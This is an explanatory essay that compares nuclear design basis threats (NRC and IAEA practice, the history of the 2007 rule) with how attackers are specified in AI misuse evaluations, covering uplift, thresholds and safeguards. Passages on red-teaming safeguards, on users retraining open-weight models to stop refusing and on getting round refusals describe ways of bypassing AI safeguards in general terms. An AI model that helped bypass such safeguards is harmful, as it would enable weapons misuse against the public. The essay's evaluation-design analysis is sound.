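# Design basis threats and the specification of attackers in AI misuse evaluations

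## What is a design basis threat, and why compare it with AI misuse testing?

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, writes it. According to the NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, it describes the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary." DBTs have been in the NRC's regulations since 1979 and are binding on commercial power reactors and Category I fuel cycle facilities, which process material usable in a weapon. The term "design basis" comes from safety engineering, where it means the conditions a plant must survive, such as an earthquake of a stated size. A DBT adds a human attacker to those conditions.

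The regulator decides how strong an attacker to prepare for, and the licensee, the company that holds the licence to run the facility, decides how to stop that attacker. For reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.55 Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities* requires the licensee to be able at all times to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise threats "up to and including" the sabotage DBT. The aim is to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, and the standard is "high assurance", which is less than certainty. Each licensee studies its own site and writes security plans to suit it, which the NRC reviews and approves. Some measures are the same for every licensee, though. For example, a reactor's control room must resist bullets.

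A regulator could also do without a DBT. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes security guidance for its member states, describes the alternatives in a 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator works out the plausible attacks, keeps the threat information to itself and gives facilities a list of measures to install. It can base that list on a representative threat statement, a less detailed description of the attacker that the IAEA suggests mainly for lower-risk material. Under a performance-based approach, the regulator gives the company the DBT, the company turns it into attack scenarios for its own site, and the regulator judges whether the defence would work. The IAEA argues that a DBT directs money towards specific threats instead of generic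 ones, allows the defence to fit an unusual site, and gives both sides a fixed baseline for judging that defence. However, the regulator and the company both need people with the expertise to do the analysis.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to move further in this direction by replacing some of its prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), still presents protection against the DBTs as the purpose of the physical protection rules.

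US regulations contain two DBTs because they address two harms. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate attack on a plant or its fuel that could expose people to radiation. Theft or diversion is the removal of nuclear material, whether by outsiders or by people with legitimate access to it. The theft DBT covers only "formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material", which are amounts of plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium above a threshold set by the NRC. When it revised the rule, the NRC (2007) explained that the sabotage DBT generally applies to power reactors and Category I fuel facilities, and the theft DBT to Category I fuel facilities. The uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is enriched far too little for a bomb, so a power company worries mostly about sabotage. The two attackers described in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* are nearly identical,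 and both have military training and inside help. The defender's job still differs, because a thief has to get the material off the site, while a saboteur can succeed without leaving.

A DBT is based on a threat assessment, but the two are different. A threat assessment is the state's wider study of who might attack and what they could do. Officials compile it from intelligence, police information and open sources, and under the IAEA's guidance it should cover every known credible threat, along with the motives, intentions and capabilities behind each. Officials then decide what the DBT will cover. They drop attackers who could not cause unacceptable harm, or who show neither the motive nor the intention to, and adjust what remains for policy reasons, including caution about poor data and the cost of protection. They also set a level of capability above which the state, rather than the company,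 has the main responsibility for the response. A DBT is therefore a poor guide to the worst attack that could happen. A facility can meet its DBT in full and still be unable to defeat a stronger attacker alone, which the IAEA's scheme openly allows for.

### Misuse evaluations, uplift, thresholds and safeguards

AI developers have to think about attackers too, but theirs are customers or people who have downloaded a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Its example is a hacker who gets help attacking critical infrastructure. The other standard worry is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

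A misuse evaluation tests how much a model could help such a person. Three methods dominate, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In automated tests, the model answers questions or carries out tasks with no human partner. One such test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorate-level training, on practical problems in virology laboratories. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group access to a model, withhold it from a comparable group, and set both the same tasks. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search.

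Uplift is the gain that such a trial tries to measure: what an attacker can achieve with the model, over and above what the same attacker could achieve without it. For an attacker *a* and a given task, one simple way to write it is

uplift(*a*) = P(*a* succeeds with the model) − P(*a* succeeds without the model)

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They subtract the result without AI from the result with AI, then add up the differences across all routes. By this measure, a model can add harm by making attempts more frequent, even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

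Developers connect test results to action through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said stronger protection is needed. These thresholds usually appear in a frontier safety policy, the developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding to the results. Such policies became standard after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the research group METR that found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Thresholds can measure different things. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 depends on uplift that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold of April 2025 depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and includes no comparison with a world without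 the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

A safeguard is a measure that prevents or hinders harmful use. Shah and colleagues list several: training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask for, restricting a dangerous capability to vetted customers, and securing the model's trained parameters (its "weights") against theft. Most of these work only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can train it to stop refusing.

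### Uplift to whom?

Suppose a developer tests a new model and announces that it gives "no meaningful uplift" towards some kind of attack. The announcement doesn't specify the attacker, which is *a* in the formula above. A reader cannot tell what the developer has found until it says what kind of attacker it has in mind and how much skill, money, equipment and time that attacker has.

Suppose a novice completes a task 2 per cent of the time alone and 12 per cent of the time with the model, while a specialist completes it 80 per cent of the time alone and 81 per cent with the model. The uplift is ten percentage points for the novice and one for the specialist, so a report of "no meaningful uplift" might be fair for specialists and badly misleading for novices. On a harder task, the specialist might gain a great deal by knowing enough to act on a good suggestion, while the novice fails with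 or without the model. Uplift need not rise or fall steadily with skill, so a result for one kind of attacker is weak evidence about another.

Assumptions about an attacker's money and time are less visible, and are often contained in technical settings. Evaluators of AI models commonly report pass@*k*, a score that counts a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects the time and funds that a given attacker could sustain. The choice can change a model's score considerably, and it is an assumption about the attacker even if nobody states it. Evaluations can also leave assumptions about equipment unstated. A trial of written questions does not measure what its participants could do in a laboratory, or whether they could get access to one.

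Developers sometimes name the attacker, which makes their statements more useful. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is not a finding about a lone amateur. Zhang also finds unexplained labels, such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced", in developers' policies.

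If a developer means that the model gives no uplift to anyone, the claim is much larger. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), it assumes that the evaluation team is better than any real attacker at finding dangerous uses of the model, because the only evidence of safety is that the team found none. Shah and colleagues describe the inference from "we could not cause harm with it" to "nobody could" as naive unless further considerations support it, since a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. An unqualified claim is therefore still based on a particular attacker, the evaluation team, with whatever staff, budget and time it had.

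The DBT is of interest for the narrow reason that nuclear regulators have spent nearly half a century describing the attacker in writing before anyone tests the defence. Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common in work on AI governance, and critics often reply that the two fields differ too much for the analogy to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, concludes that researchers use the analogy for several purposes that do not depend on the two being alike. Zhang also wants AI evaluators to fix their attacker in advance, but draws on a different precedent, the pre-analysis plan, in which medical and economic researchers commit to a method before they see the data.

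### Three questions to keep apart

A DBT is used to assess whether a facility's defence of guards, barriers, alarms and procedures can withstand an attacker. The attacker's abilities are fixed at the start, and the result is a judgement about the defence.

Some evaluations test whether a model makes an attacker more capable, and these may include no defence at all. Evaluators measure what the attacker, or a stand-in for one, can do with the model and without it. Evaluators still have to specify the attacker's starting abilities, but here those abilities determine the baseline that is subtracted from the result with the model.

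*Does a safeguard stop an attacker from using the model?* The attacker is again an opponent, and the defender protects access to a capability. Shah and colleagues clearly separate this question from the one about uplift. They use capability evaluations to find out whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming to find out whether its safeguards are good enough. Because a real attacker might spend more effort than the red team, they would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

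An evaluator who does not test a model's knowledge separately from its refusals can get a reassuring result for the wrong reason. If participants in an uplift trial use a model that refuses dangerous requests, and they do no better than the control group, the model may lack the relevant knowledge or may have it but refuse to provide it. The two explanations call for different responses, because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

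The relevant attacker can also differ between questions. How much a person gains from a model's advice on biology depends largely on what they already know about the subject, while getting past a safeguard takes skill with AI systems, and stealing the weights takes skill at breaking into computer networks. Google DeepMind's policy, as Zhang quotes it, relies on this difference. The company thinks the people likely to gain most help towards such weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model. This argument works only while the weights stay private. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and users can remove many of its safeguards, so the developer has to rely mainly on its assessment of uplift.

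## What does a nuclear threat specification say about the attacker?

The public text of the two US DBTs, one for sabotage and one for theft, takes up about a page in a section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Purpose and scope*. It describes how the attackers might behave, how committed they are and what sorts of equipment they carry, but not how many there are or how large a bomb they bring.

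### The attacker in the US rule

The attack can be a violent assault from outside, an entry by stealth or a deception, which can include a diversion. A licensee has to prepare for attackers operating in each of four modes: a single group using one entry point, several groups using several entry points, a mixture of groups and individuals using several entry points, and individuals who each use a separate one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current wording, that a plan able to stop only a single group, or only a number of smaller groups, would fail the rule. It added that splitting up does not always help the attackers, since some defences are weaker against a concentrated force.

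The attackers have military training and skills, and they are "willing to kill or be killed". They also know enough to identify the equipment or locations that matter to a successful attack. The NRC noted that this knowledge could come from someone who works at the site. A defence therefore cannot rely on the attackers retreating under fire or being unfamiliar with the site.

The rule mentions inside help twice. The outside attackers have knowledgeable help from inside, which can be passive (providing information), active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining in the violence) or both. The rule also lists "an internal threat" as a separate item. The NRC avoided wording that would limit either item to one person, but it did limit who counts as an insider. Police officers and National Guard soldiers posted at a plant's boundary do not work for the licensee, and the NRC does not regulate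 them. The NRC would treat an attacker who had infiltrated one of those units and came to the site with it as an outside attacker using deception.

The regulation describes the attackers' equipment in broad classes. The attackers have hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and good long-range accuracy, incapacitating agents, and explosives for breaking in or destroying parts of the facility. They can use land and water vehicles to move people and equipment. They can also attack with a vehicle bomb, on land or on water, and may time it to coincide with an assault on foot. The regulation refers to "suitable weapons, including" the automatic ones. The NRC chose the word "including" to keep the range flexible, so the named weapons are examples rather than a maximum.

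The last item is "a cyber attack". In its explanation of the rule, the NRC described this as an ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and program code, deny access to systems, or stop computers and the equipment they control. The item covers attackers inside and outside the facility.

The rule does not specify the attackers' motive, nationality, organisation, budget or preparation time. The NRC said that the DBT does not focus on identity or sponsorship because it defines a range of attacks and capabilities. The DBT is also not meant as the worst case. The agency said there is no theoretical limit to the attacks people can imagine, so its staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. It also left out the effects of an attack. Congress had told it to consider fires, especially long ones, and it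 replied that a DBT describes the attackers and does not cover fires because they are effects of an attack.

### Sabotage and theft side by side

The two DBTs have only one substantive difference in wording. In the sabotage text, vehicles can carry people and their equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", the parts of a plant that hold equipment essential to safety. In the theft text, the same vehicles have no stated destination. The attackers otherwise have the same training, weapons, inside help, vehicle bombs and cyber capability.

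The two groups of licensees may still prepare for different attacks. The NRC stated that the two DBTs have the same legal requirements, but that its more detailed documents differ on how reactors and Category I fuel facilities should meet them. Those differences are classified. The public texts used to differ more. Until 2007, only the theft DBT explicitly included attackers working in two or more teams and a conspiracy among insiders, and only the sabotage DBT included a vehicle bomb.

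### What the public cannot read

A licensee could not design a defence from the public text alone, because it would need to know how many attackers to expect before deciding how many guards to employ, and how large a bomb to expect before deciding how far away to stop vehicles. The NRC puts such details in documents that it withholds from the public.

The public rule is the only part with legal force. Two adversary characteristics documents, one for sabotage and one for theft, add details such as specific weapons and ammunition, and are based largely on intelligence. They contain classified material or Safeguards Information, which is unclassified security information that the NRC restricts to people who qualify for access and need to know it. Two regulatory guides explain how to apply the DBTs. The NRC described the sabotage guide, RG 5.69, as containing Safeguards Information, and the theft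 guide, RG 5.70, as classified.

The withheld documents are guidance, so the NRC can update them after reviewing the threat without going through the public process for changing a regulation. Any update has to stay within the scope of the public text, but phrases such as "suitable weapons" and "an internal threat" are broad enough to allow considerable changes. In 2007 the NRC agreed that it should carry out a documented evaluation whenever a change in the threat led it to change the guidance.

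Access depends on need as well as trust. While the 2007 rule was in draft, the NRC showed the supporting documents to licensees, to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. Others had to comment on the rule without them. Several objected, and the NRC replied that people could still comment on the number of attackers, the amount of explosives and the types of weapons, and that some had.

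The IAEA similarly advises its member states to protect as sensitive information any threat statement that a facility uses to design or evaluate its security, because disclosure could compromise that security. In the United States, this secrecy means that outsiders can check which kinds of attack the DBT covers but not how strong an attack it assumes. For example, anyone can confirm that a plant must be ready for attackers who arrive by boat, but not how many would be on board.

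### Where the licensee's duty ends

Under its published principle, the NRC sets the DBT at the largest attacker that it judges a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Plant guards generally have only the weapons that civilians can obtain, and the NRC reasoned that it would be unreasonable to specify an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. In 2005 Congress gave the agency power to authorise more sophisticated weapons for guards, and the agency accepted that better defences might one day make a stronger DBT reasonable. The specified attacker therefore depends partly on what the law lets the defender do, as well as on the threat.

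For example, the NRC considered adding attack from the air to the DBT but decided against it, because active defence would take weapons such as ground-based missiles, which are the military's responsibility. The armed forces and the agencies that oversee aviation are responsible for preventing such an attack, but the licensee still has to limit the damage. In February 2002, the NRC ordered plants to work out how they would keep the reactor core, the containment building and the spent fuel pool cool after losing large areas of the site to explosions or fire.

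A much older rule also limits the duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), or 10 CFR 50.13, exempts applicants for reactor licences from having to add protection aimed specifically at attacks by the country's enemies, who can be foreign governments or anyone else, or at the effects of weapons that the United States uses or deploys in its own defence. The NRC recalled that the rule dates from a time when people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, and that its main purpose was to make clear that private companies did not have to fight off foreign armed forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* extends the exclusion to early site permits and standard reactor designs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* includes it in Part 53, which the NRC completed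 in March 2026 as a licensing framework suited to advanced reactors.

The DBT defines attackers by what they can do, whereas 50.13, the 1967 rule, depends on who they are. 50.13 therefore does not mark the upper edge of the DBT, with criminals and terrorists below it and hostile states above. An attacking force outside the specified range is "beyond-DBT" whoever sent it. In its comments on the draft of the 2007 rule, the industry argued that any increase in the DBT would conflict with 50.13. The NRC rejected the argument, and it can strengthen the DBT without necessarily coming into conflict with the older rule. If a foreign government sent a small team with abilities inside the DBT, the licensee's ordinary defences would already be suited to stopping it, even though the licensee had no duty to build anything specifically against that government.

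No precise line separates the company's job from the government's when a threat exceeds the DBT. Several people who commented on the 2007 rule wanted one, but the NRC answered that a set boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It said that it shared responsibility for defending critical infrastructure with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, other federal agencies and the police. The NRC cannot make plant guards federal employees or require troops to protect a plant. It relies instead on planning with local police, on reporting rules that alert the federal government quickly, and on exercises such as one in March 2006, when officials from several departments talked through an aircraft attack on a plant. It expects a plant's guards to keep fighting an attacker who is too strong for them until help comes, even as they become less effective.

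The IAEA draws the line more explicitly, at a threshold of attacker capability above which the state has the main responsibility. The state's contingency plan should cover threats above that threshold and coordinate the state's response with the facility's. The facility may still have to help protect against these threats or limit their consequences. The IAEA expects states to weigh cost and the effect on operations when they choose the threshold.

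### The IAEA's attributes

The IAEA leaves each state to specify its own attackers, but lists twenty attributes that a state should investigate for each threat it identifies. Some cover the attackers' motives, intentions, persistence and willingness to take risks, including with their own lives. Others cover resources, such as the number of people (support staff as well as the attack force), funding, weapons, explosives, tools and transport. The list also includes skills, such as engineering, military experience and tricking staff into revealing information, and knowledge of things like the facility's layout and suppliers. The last entry is local support, including sympathisers. The IAEA concedes that data may not exist on every attribute for every threat.

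A DBT is more compact. The IAEA's model is a form that the state fills in once for armed attackers and once for unarmed ones. The form no longer has an entry for motive, although it does have one for whether the attackers aim at theft, sabotage or both. The public US text covers some of the form's entries, and the others are covered in the withheld documents or not at all.

| Attribute | Public text of the Code of Federal Regulations | What the IAEA model asks for |
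| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attackers | Groups, individuals or both; no figure | A number |
| Funding | Not mentioned | Low or high |
| Commitment | Willing to kill or be killed | Willingness to kill and willingness to die, each yes or no |
| Inside help | Active, passive or both | Active or passive; violent or non-violent; what access the insider has |
| Weapons | "Suitable", including hand-held automatic weapons | Automatic or semi-automatic weapons, side arms, knives |
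| Explosives | Hand-carried explosives; vehicle bombs on land and water | Type and quantity |
| Route | Land and water vehicles | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| Cyber capability | "A cyber attack" | Software and hardware tools, expertise, persistence, influence over the supply chain |

The largest gap is in cyber capability. The model classifies attackers by whether they use standard or commercial software or write their own, and by whether they know office computers, industrial control systems, or both. The IAEA thinks it very unlikely that a cyber attack alone could get nuclear material out of a facility. It is more concerned about a "blended" attack, in which, for example, armed intruders use electronically forged passes or someone disables the measures that would detect or delay them.

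The IAEA defines an insider as someone with authorised access to a facility, an activity such as transport, or sensitive information. An insider may take the job in order to attack, or may become a threat later, perhaps through a grievance or coercion. Insiders can act alone or help people outside, and outsiders can also deceive them into helping. The model specifies what kind of access they have, because a security guard, a maintenance technician and someone who handles nuclear material could each do different damage. For cyber threats, it specifies whether the insider is an ordinary user, an administrator or an outside supplier. A supplier may never visit the site, so an assessment limited to people who enter it would miss that case.

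Under the guide, a state should also consider attacks from a distance, including by drone or missile, when it assesses the threat, but it need not make the facility responsible for stopping them. The US government, for example, keeps responsibility for dealing with aircraft attacks mainly for itself.

### When a representative threat statement is enough

The IAEA recommends that states consider a full DBT for theft of Category I nuclear material, sabotage that could have high radiological consequences, and any other case where the consequences would be severe. A representative threat statement may be enough for lower-consequence material, such as many of the radioactive sources used in medicine and industry.

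A state prepares a design basis threat and a representative threat statement in much the same way, from the same national threat assessment. The process for a representative threat statement is typically less rigorous and may involve fewer organisations, and the state does not adapt the statement to a particular site. A state can write several such statements, for example one for theft and another for sabotage, or a separate one for remote attacks on computer systems.

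The IAEA says a state should consider a full DBT even for a lower-consequence target when someone is known to intend an attack, when a highly capable group exists whose intentions are unknown, or when the information is too poor to support a confident judgement. For Category 1 radioactive sources, the most dangerous class, the IAEA gives examples of both approaches. A state might use a representative threat statement to set general rules for all of them, or have the operator of a specific source design its security around a DBT.

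### Are these attacker tiers?

Nuclear threat specifications do not form a graded scale from a lone amateur to a well-funded state. The US rule contains two design basis threats (DBTs) with almost the same attacker. A representative threat statement is less detailed than a DBT, but it need not describe a weaker attacker.

The DBT varies between US sites mainly in how much of it applies, which depends largely on what an attacker could do with the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC bases its requirements on how vulnerable a plant is to attack and on the consequences of an attack. Research reactors are the clearest case. Some have held enough highly enriched uranium to count as Category I, yet in 2007 the NRC confirmed that research reactors did not have to protect against either DBT. Its reasons were that most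 of them hold limited amounts of material and that the material is hard to disperse or handle. It did not argue that attackers would be less capable at a university reactor than at a power plant. Research reactors' security plans reflect how attractive the fuel is and how much radiation an attack could release. Some commenters on the rule disagreed and wanted the same protection against theft as at any other Category I site.

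The same reasoning applied at the Catawba power plant, which received permission in 2005 to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. The plutonium technically made the plant subject to the theft DBT, but the NRC exempted it from several of the requirements against theft without changing the rule's description of the attacker. The agency judged that the fuel was not worth stealing, because plutonium made up less than six per cent of the material by weight and each assembly was over twelve feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds.

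The threat that a spent fuel store must defend against also depends on its licence. Stores with a general licence have to meet the sabotage DBT except for the waterborne bomb. In 2007, stores with a specific licence did not have to meet it at all, although one commenter observed that the two kinds held nearly identical fuel in identical casks. The NRC acknowledged the discrepancy but said it had no practical effect because other requirements, including a 2002 order, gave both kinds equivalent protection. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would make the rules for the two kinds more consistent and let some stores away from a reactor's protected area adopt security suited to their own risk.

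Some features of the IAEA's guide resemble tiers. A state can group attackers into types such as "terrorists", "criminals" or "extremists", but the IAEA wants the state to define each type by specific attributes, and the types have no set order. The IAEA also warns against building a type from the most extreme value of every attribute, because the combination has to be one that could realistically occur in a single attacker. The model's armed and unarmed columns aren't ranked either. Both can apply to the same facility, and an unarmed group might have better computer skills than an armed one. The threshold between the facility's responsibilities and the state's does rank attackers by capability, but it divides them into only two groups.

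States can also define threat levels in advance, each with extra security measures for facilities to introduce. These levels mark how serious the threat is at a given time. A facility might move up a level because of new intelligence and move down again later, without any change in its DBT.

Grading by consequence suits a regulator that knows in advance what material each site holds and can estimate the harm if it were stolen or released. The regulator can then require a similar standard of defence wherever the harm would be similar, without first ranking every potential attacker.

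## How is the specification drawn up and revised?

No single organisation knows enough to write a DBT. Intelligence agencies know about potential attackers, the regulator knows what harm an attack could do, and the company running a facility knows the site. The IAEA's 2021 guide describes a five-step process for combining this knowledge. The state assigns responsibilities, its agencies assess the threat, one agency turns the assessment into a DBT, the regulator and the companies apply the DBT, and the agencies keep it up to date.

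### From intelligence to a DBT

The state begins by deciding which agency will lead the threat assessment and which will lead the writing of the DBT. They can be different agencies if the state has a tested way of coordinating them. The IAEA wants these roles settled before the assessment starts. It suggests involving the intelligence services, the interior and foreign ministries, the police, the armed forces, customs and border agencies, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator.

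Companies can also report threats specific to their own sites and tell the regulator how a proposed DBT would affect their costs, operations and safety. This information is useful, but providing it gives a company some influence over how the regulator defines the attacker it must defend against. The US Government Accountability Office raised this concern about the NRC in 2006.

In the second step, the agencies collect information about everyone who might attack, including insiders and people who would attack only through computers. The IAEA advises against relying on any single source, and suggests using Interpol, incident reports from companies, international databases and the press as well as secret intelligence. Agencies may need written agreements before they can share secrets. They should also study attacks on other critical infrastructure, which may show what an attack on a nuclear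 site could look like.

Analysts then decide how much of this to believe. They consider whether each source is trustworthy and has the technical expertise to understand what it is reporting. The police and intelligence agencies state how confident they are in what they supplied, and the analysts discard whatever is not credible. This often exposes gaps, so they collect more information. The result is the written threat assessment, with its supporting evidence. It does not contain attack scenarios, which come later.

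The IAEA warns that a defence designed only for known threats might fail against future ones. It therefore asks analysts to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, possible developments in technology, and attackers who plan in several stages over a long period.

In the third step, officials turn the assessment into a DBT. They first identify the places where an attack could have radiological consequences that the state defines as unacceptable. They then check whether each attacker is capable of attacking those targets, and consider the motives and intentions of those who are. The IAEA urges caution before excluding a highly capable attacker who seems to lack a motive, particularly if the evidence about motive is weak.

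Officials should not exclude an attacker from the DBT on the grounds that a facility's existing guards and barriers would stop it. If they did, the company could later remove those defences because nothing in the DBT called for them. Officials also record why they excluded each attacker, so that they can reconsider if new information undermines the reason.

They then group the remaining attackers into types and adjust the types for policy reasons. The IAEA expects most of these adjustments to make the specified attacker stronger. For example, a state may want a margin for poor data or for threats that grow over time, or it may want to keep the confidence of its own public and neighbouring countries. Weighing costs and benefits can make the attacker weaker. For this, the state compares the cost of protecting nuclear sites with what it spends on protecting other things that could cause similar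 harm, such as explosives, chemicals and biological agents.

Officials then tailor the description to particular transport routes or facilities, taking account of each facility's location, design and any local threats. Other agencies and affected parties comment on the draft, but the lead agency makes the final decision. For a new facility, the state may specify a stronger attacker than the current assessment supports, because adding defences after a plant has opened can be expensive.

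In the fourth step, the companies design their defences around the DBT. The regulator helps each company define the attack scenarios for its site. The company can operate the facility once the regulator has approved the resulting security plan. Emergency planners also use the threat assessment, since an attack could release radiation.

### When to look again

The fifth step is review. The IAEA suggests repeating the threat assessment process periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months. Some events should prompt a review sooner:

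- an attack or other event anywhere in the world, nuclear or not, that significantly changes the threat or how officials perceive it
- a change in law, policy or international arrangements that alters who is responsible for what
- a change at a facility that could alter the consequences of an attack, such as the use of more highly enriched material
- a proposal from a government agency, a technical support organisation or a company

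The third item can lead to a stricter or a less strict DBT. If a country sends its highly enriched uranium back to the supplier, there is less to steal, and the old DBT may be stricter than necessary.

A review need not lead to a revision. Officials revise the assessment if it no longer covers all credible threats, and they revise the DBT if the assessment has changed fundamentally. They may also revise the DBT alone, because of a change in policy or lessons from designing defences.

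If an attacker turns out to have an unexpected capability, the IAEA advises the agencies and companies to deal with it immediately, separately from the DBT if necessary, and to revise the DBT afterwards. It also recommends a standing arrangement for passing threat information to companies. If a company hears of a new threat informally, it should tell the regulator, which then works out with other agencies how urgently to act.

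### The US rule from 1979 to 2003

The first DBTs date from 1979, and each revision since then has followed an attack. The NRC's summary of the 2007 rule does not explain what prompted the first ones.

In February 1993, a man drove a station wagon through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into its turbine building. Later that month, terrorists exploded a van bomb beneath the World Trade Center in New York. In August 1994, the NRC added a bomb carried by a four-wheel-drive land vehicle to the sabotage DBT.

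After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed its security requirements again and concluded that parts of the DBTs were too weak. It consulted federal, state and local agencies and the industry, and studied intelligence on what potential attackers could do. On 29 April 2003, almost twenty months after the attacks, it issued orders supplementing the DBTs for power reactors and Category I fuel facilities.

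The details of the strengthened attacker were not public, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later listed the kinds of improvement the orders required. Licensees had to strengthen their guard forces, increase patrols, add guard posts and barriers, and check vehicles further from the plant. They also had to screen employees more thoroughly, coordinate more closely with the police and the military, and rewrite their security, training and contingency plans.

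An order applies only to the licensees it names. After some experience with these orders, the NRC decided to put their general features into a regulation covering whole classes of licensee. It also faced outside pressure. In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned it to specify an attacker at least as capable as the September 11 terrorists, with a margin of safety. The petition covered the attackers' numbers, teams, planning and willingness to die. It also asked for physical shields against aircraft, which led to a long dispute.

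### Congress's twelve factors and the 2007 rule

The Energy Policy Act, which became law on 8 August 2005, left the NRC no choice about whether to revise the DBTs. It required the agency to start a rulemaking and to consider twelve factors:

1. the events of September 11
2. physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats
3. attacks by several coordinated teams with a large number of people
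4. help from several employees of the facility
5. suicide attacks
6. attacks by water and by air
7. large explosive devices and other modern weapons
8. attackers with a sophisticated knowledge of how the facility operates
9. fires, especially long ones
10. attacks on shipments of spent fuel by several coordinated teams
11. whether plans to protect the public around a facility would be adequate in an attack
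12. theft or diversion of nuclear material

The list mixes features of an attacker with the effects of an attack and the quality of emergency planning. Only some of it could go into a description of an attacker, and the Act required the NRC only to "consider" the factors, not to include any of them. Several commenters argued that the NRC had failed to do even that, because it had left its decision on some factors until the final rule. The NRC replied that it had considered all twelve before proposing the rule and had asked for comments so that it could change its mind.

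The NRC published the proposal on 7 November 2005, three months after the Act. It allowed 75 days for comments, then added 30 more because the Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that the period included the end-of-year holidays. It received 919 comments from about 903 individuals, one county, thirteen citizens' groups, one utility and two industry groups. The final rule followed on 19 March 2007 and took effect on 18 April.

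Several factors appear in the final text, including coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks, help from insiders and attacks by water. The NRC also named cyber attack explicitly, citing the factors, the comments and information from the intelligence and police agencies. It added a bomb carried by boat and let the attackers coordinate a vehicle bomb with an assault. It deleted "four-wheel drive" from the descriptions of vehicles, so the attackers could use other kinds. In the description of weapons, it shortened "up to and including" to "including". The NRC left the biochemical part largely unchanged, since the old rule already gave attackers incapacitating agents and guards already had to have gas masks.

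Using a past attack as evidence takes judgement. Nineteen terrorists took part in the September 11 attacks, and several commenters wanted the DBT to include a comparable number of attackers. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that the government's official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, whereas the FBI counted a single act of terrorism by four teams. Depending on the interpretation, the precedent is either one attack by nineteen people or four attacks by about five people each. The NRC said that this was one part of a substantial statistical analysis it had used to set the size of the attacking force. It published neither the analysis nor the number, so outsiders could not judge how well the analysis supported the number.

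The NRC took sixteen months to get from the proposal to the final rule, which took effect about five years and seven months after the September 11 attacks. The orders had required much of the same protection since 2003, so plants were unprepared for less time than that. However, the general public could first comment formally on the new DBTs only when the NRC turned the orders into a rule.

Related regulations took longer. The NRC updated its main security requirements for power reactors in March 2009. Congress authorised more powerful weapons for guards in 2005, and the NRC's general rule on them followed in March 2023. The basic requirements for Category II material, which is less attractive to a bomb-maker than Category I, still date from 1979. According to the NRC, studies after September 11 found vulnerabilities that those requirements did not address. Only research and other non-power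 reactors held Category II material at the time, and the agency sent them letters in 2002 and 2003 confirming extra measures. It proposed a new general standard in June 2026, partly because some new reactor designs would use Category II fuel.

### Between rulemakings

Since 1979, the NRC has reviewed the threat with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies without waiting for a new rule. Its *Threat Assessment* page, last updated in March 2020, describes the process. A specialist branch follows terrorist tactics, insider threats and nuclear smuggling, and is in regular contact with the FBI, the CIA, the Department of Energy and the military's intelligence agency, among others. It sends the commissioners an *Annual Threat Environment Review*, which includes a conclusion about the threat. If significant information casts doubt on the DBTs between reviews, the staff notify the commissioners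 immediately.

The NRC's on-call Information Assessment Team, drawn from its headquarters and regional offices, assesses every reported threat to a licensed facility. It also issues threat advisories to selected licensees when they need to know about something significant.

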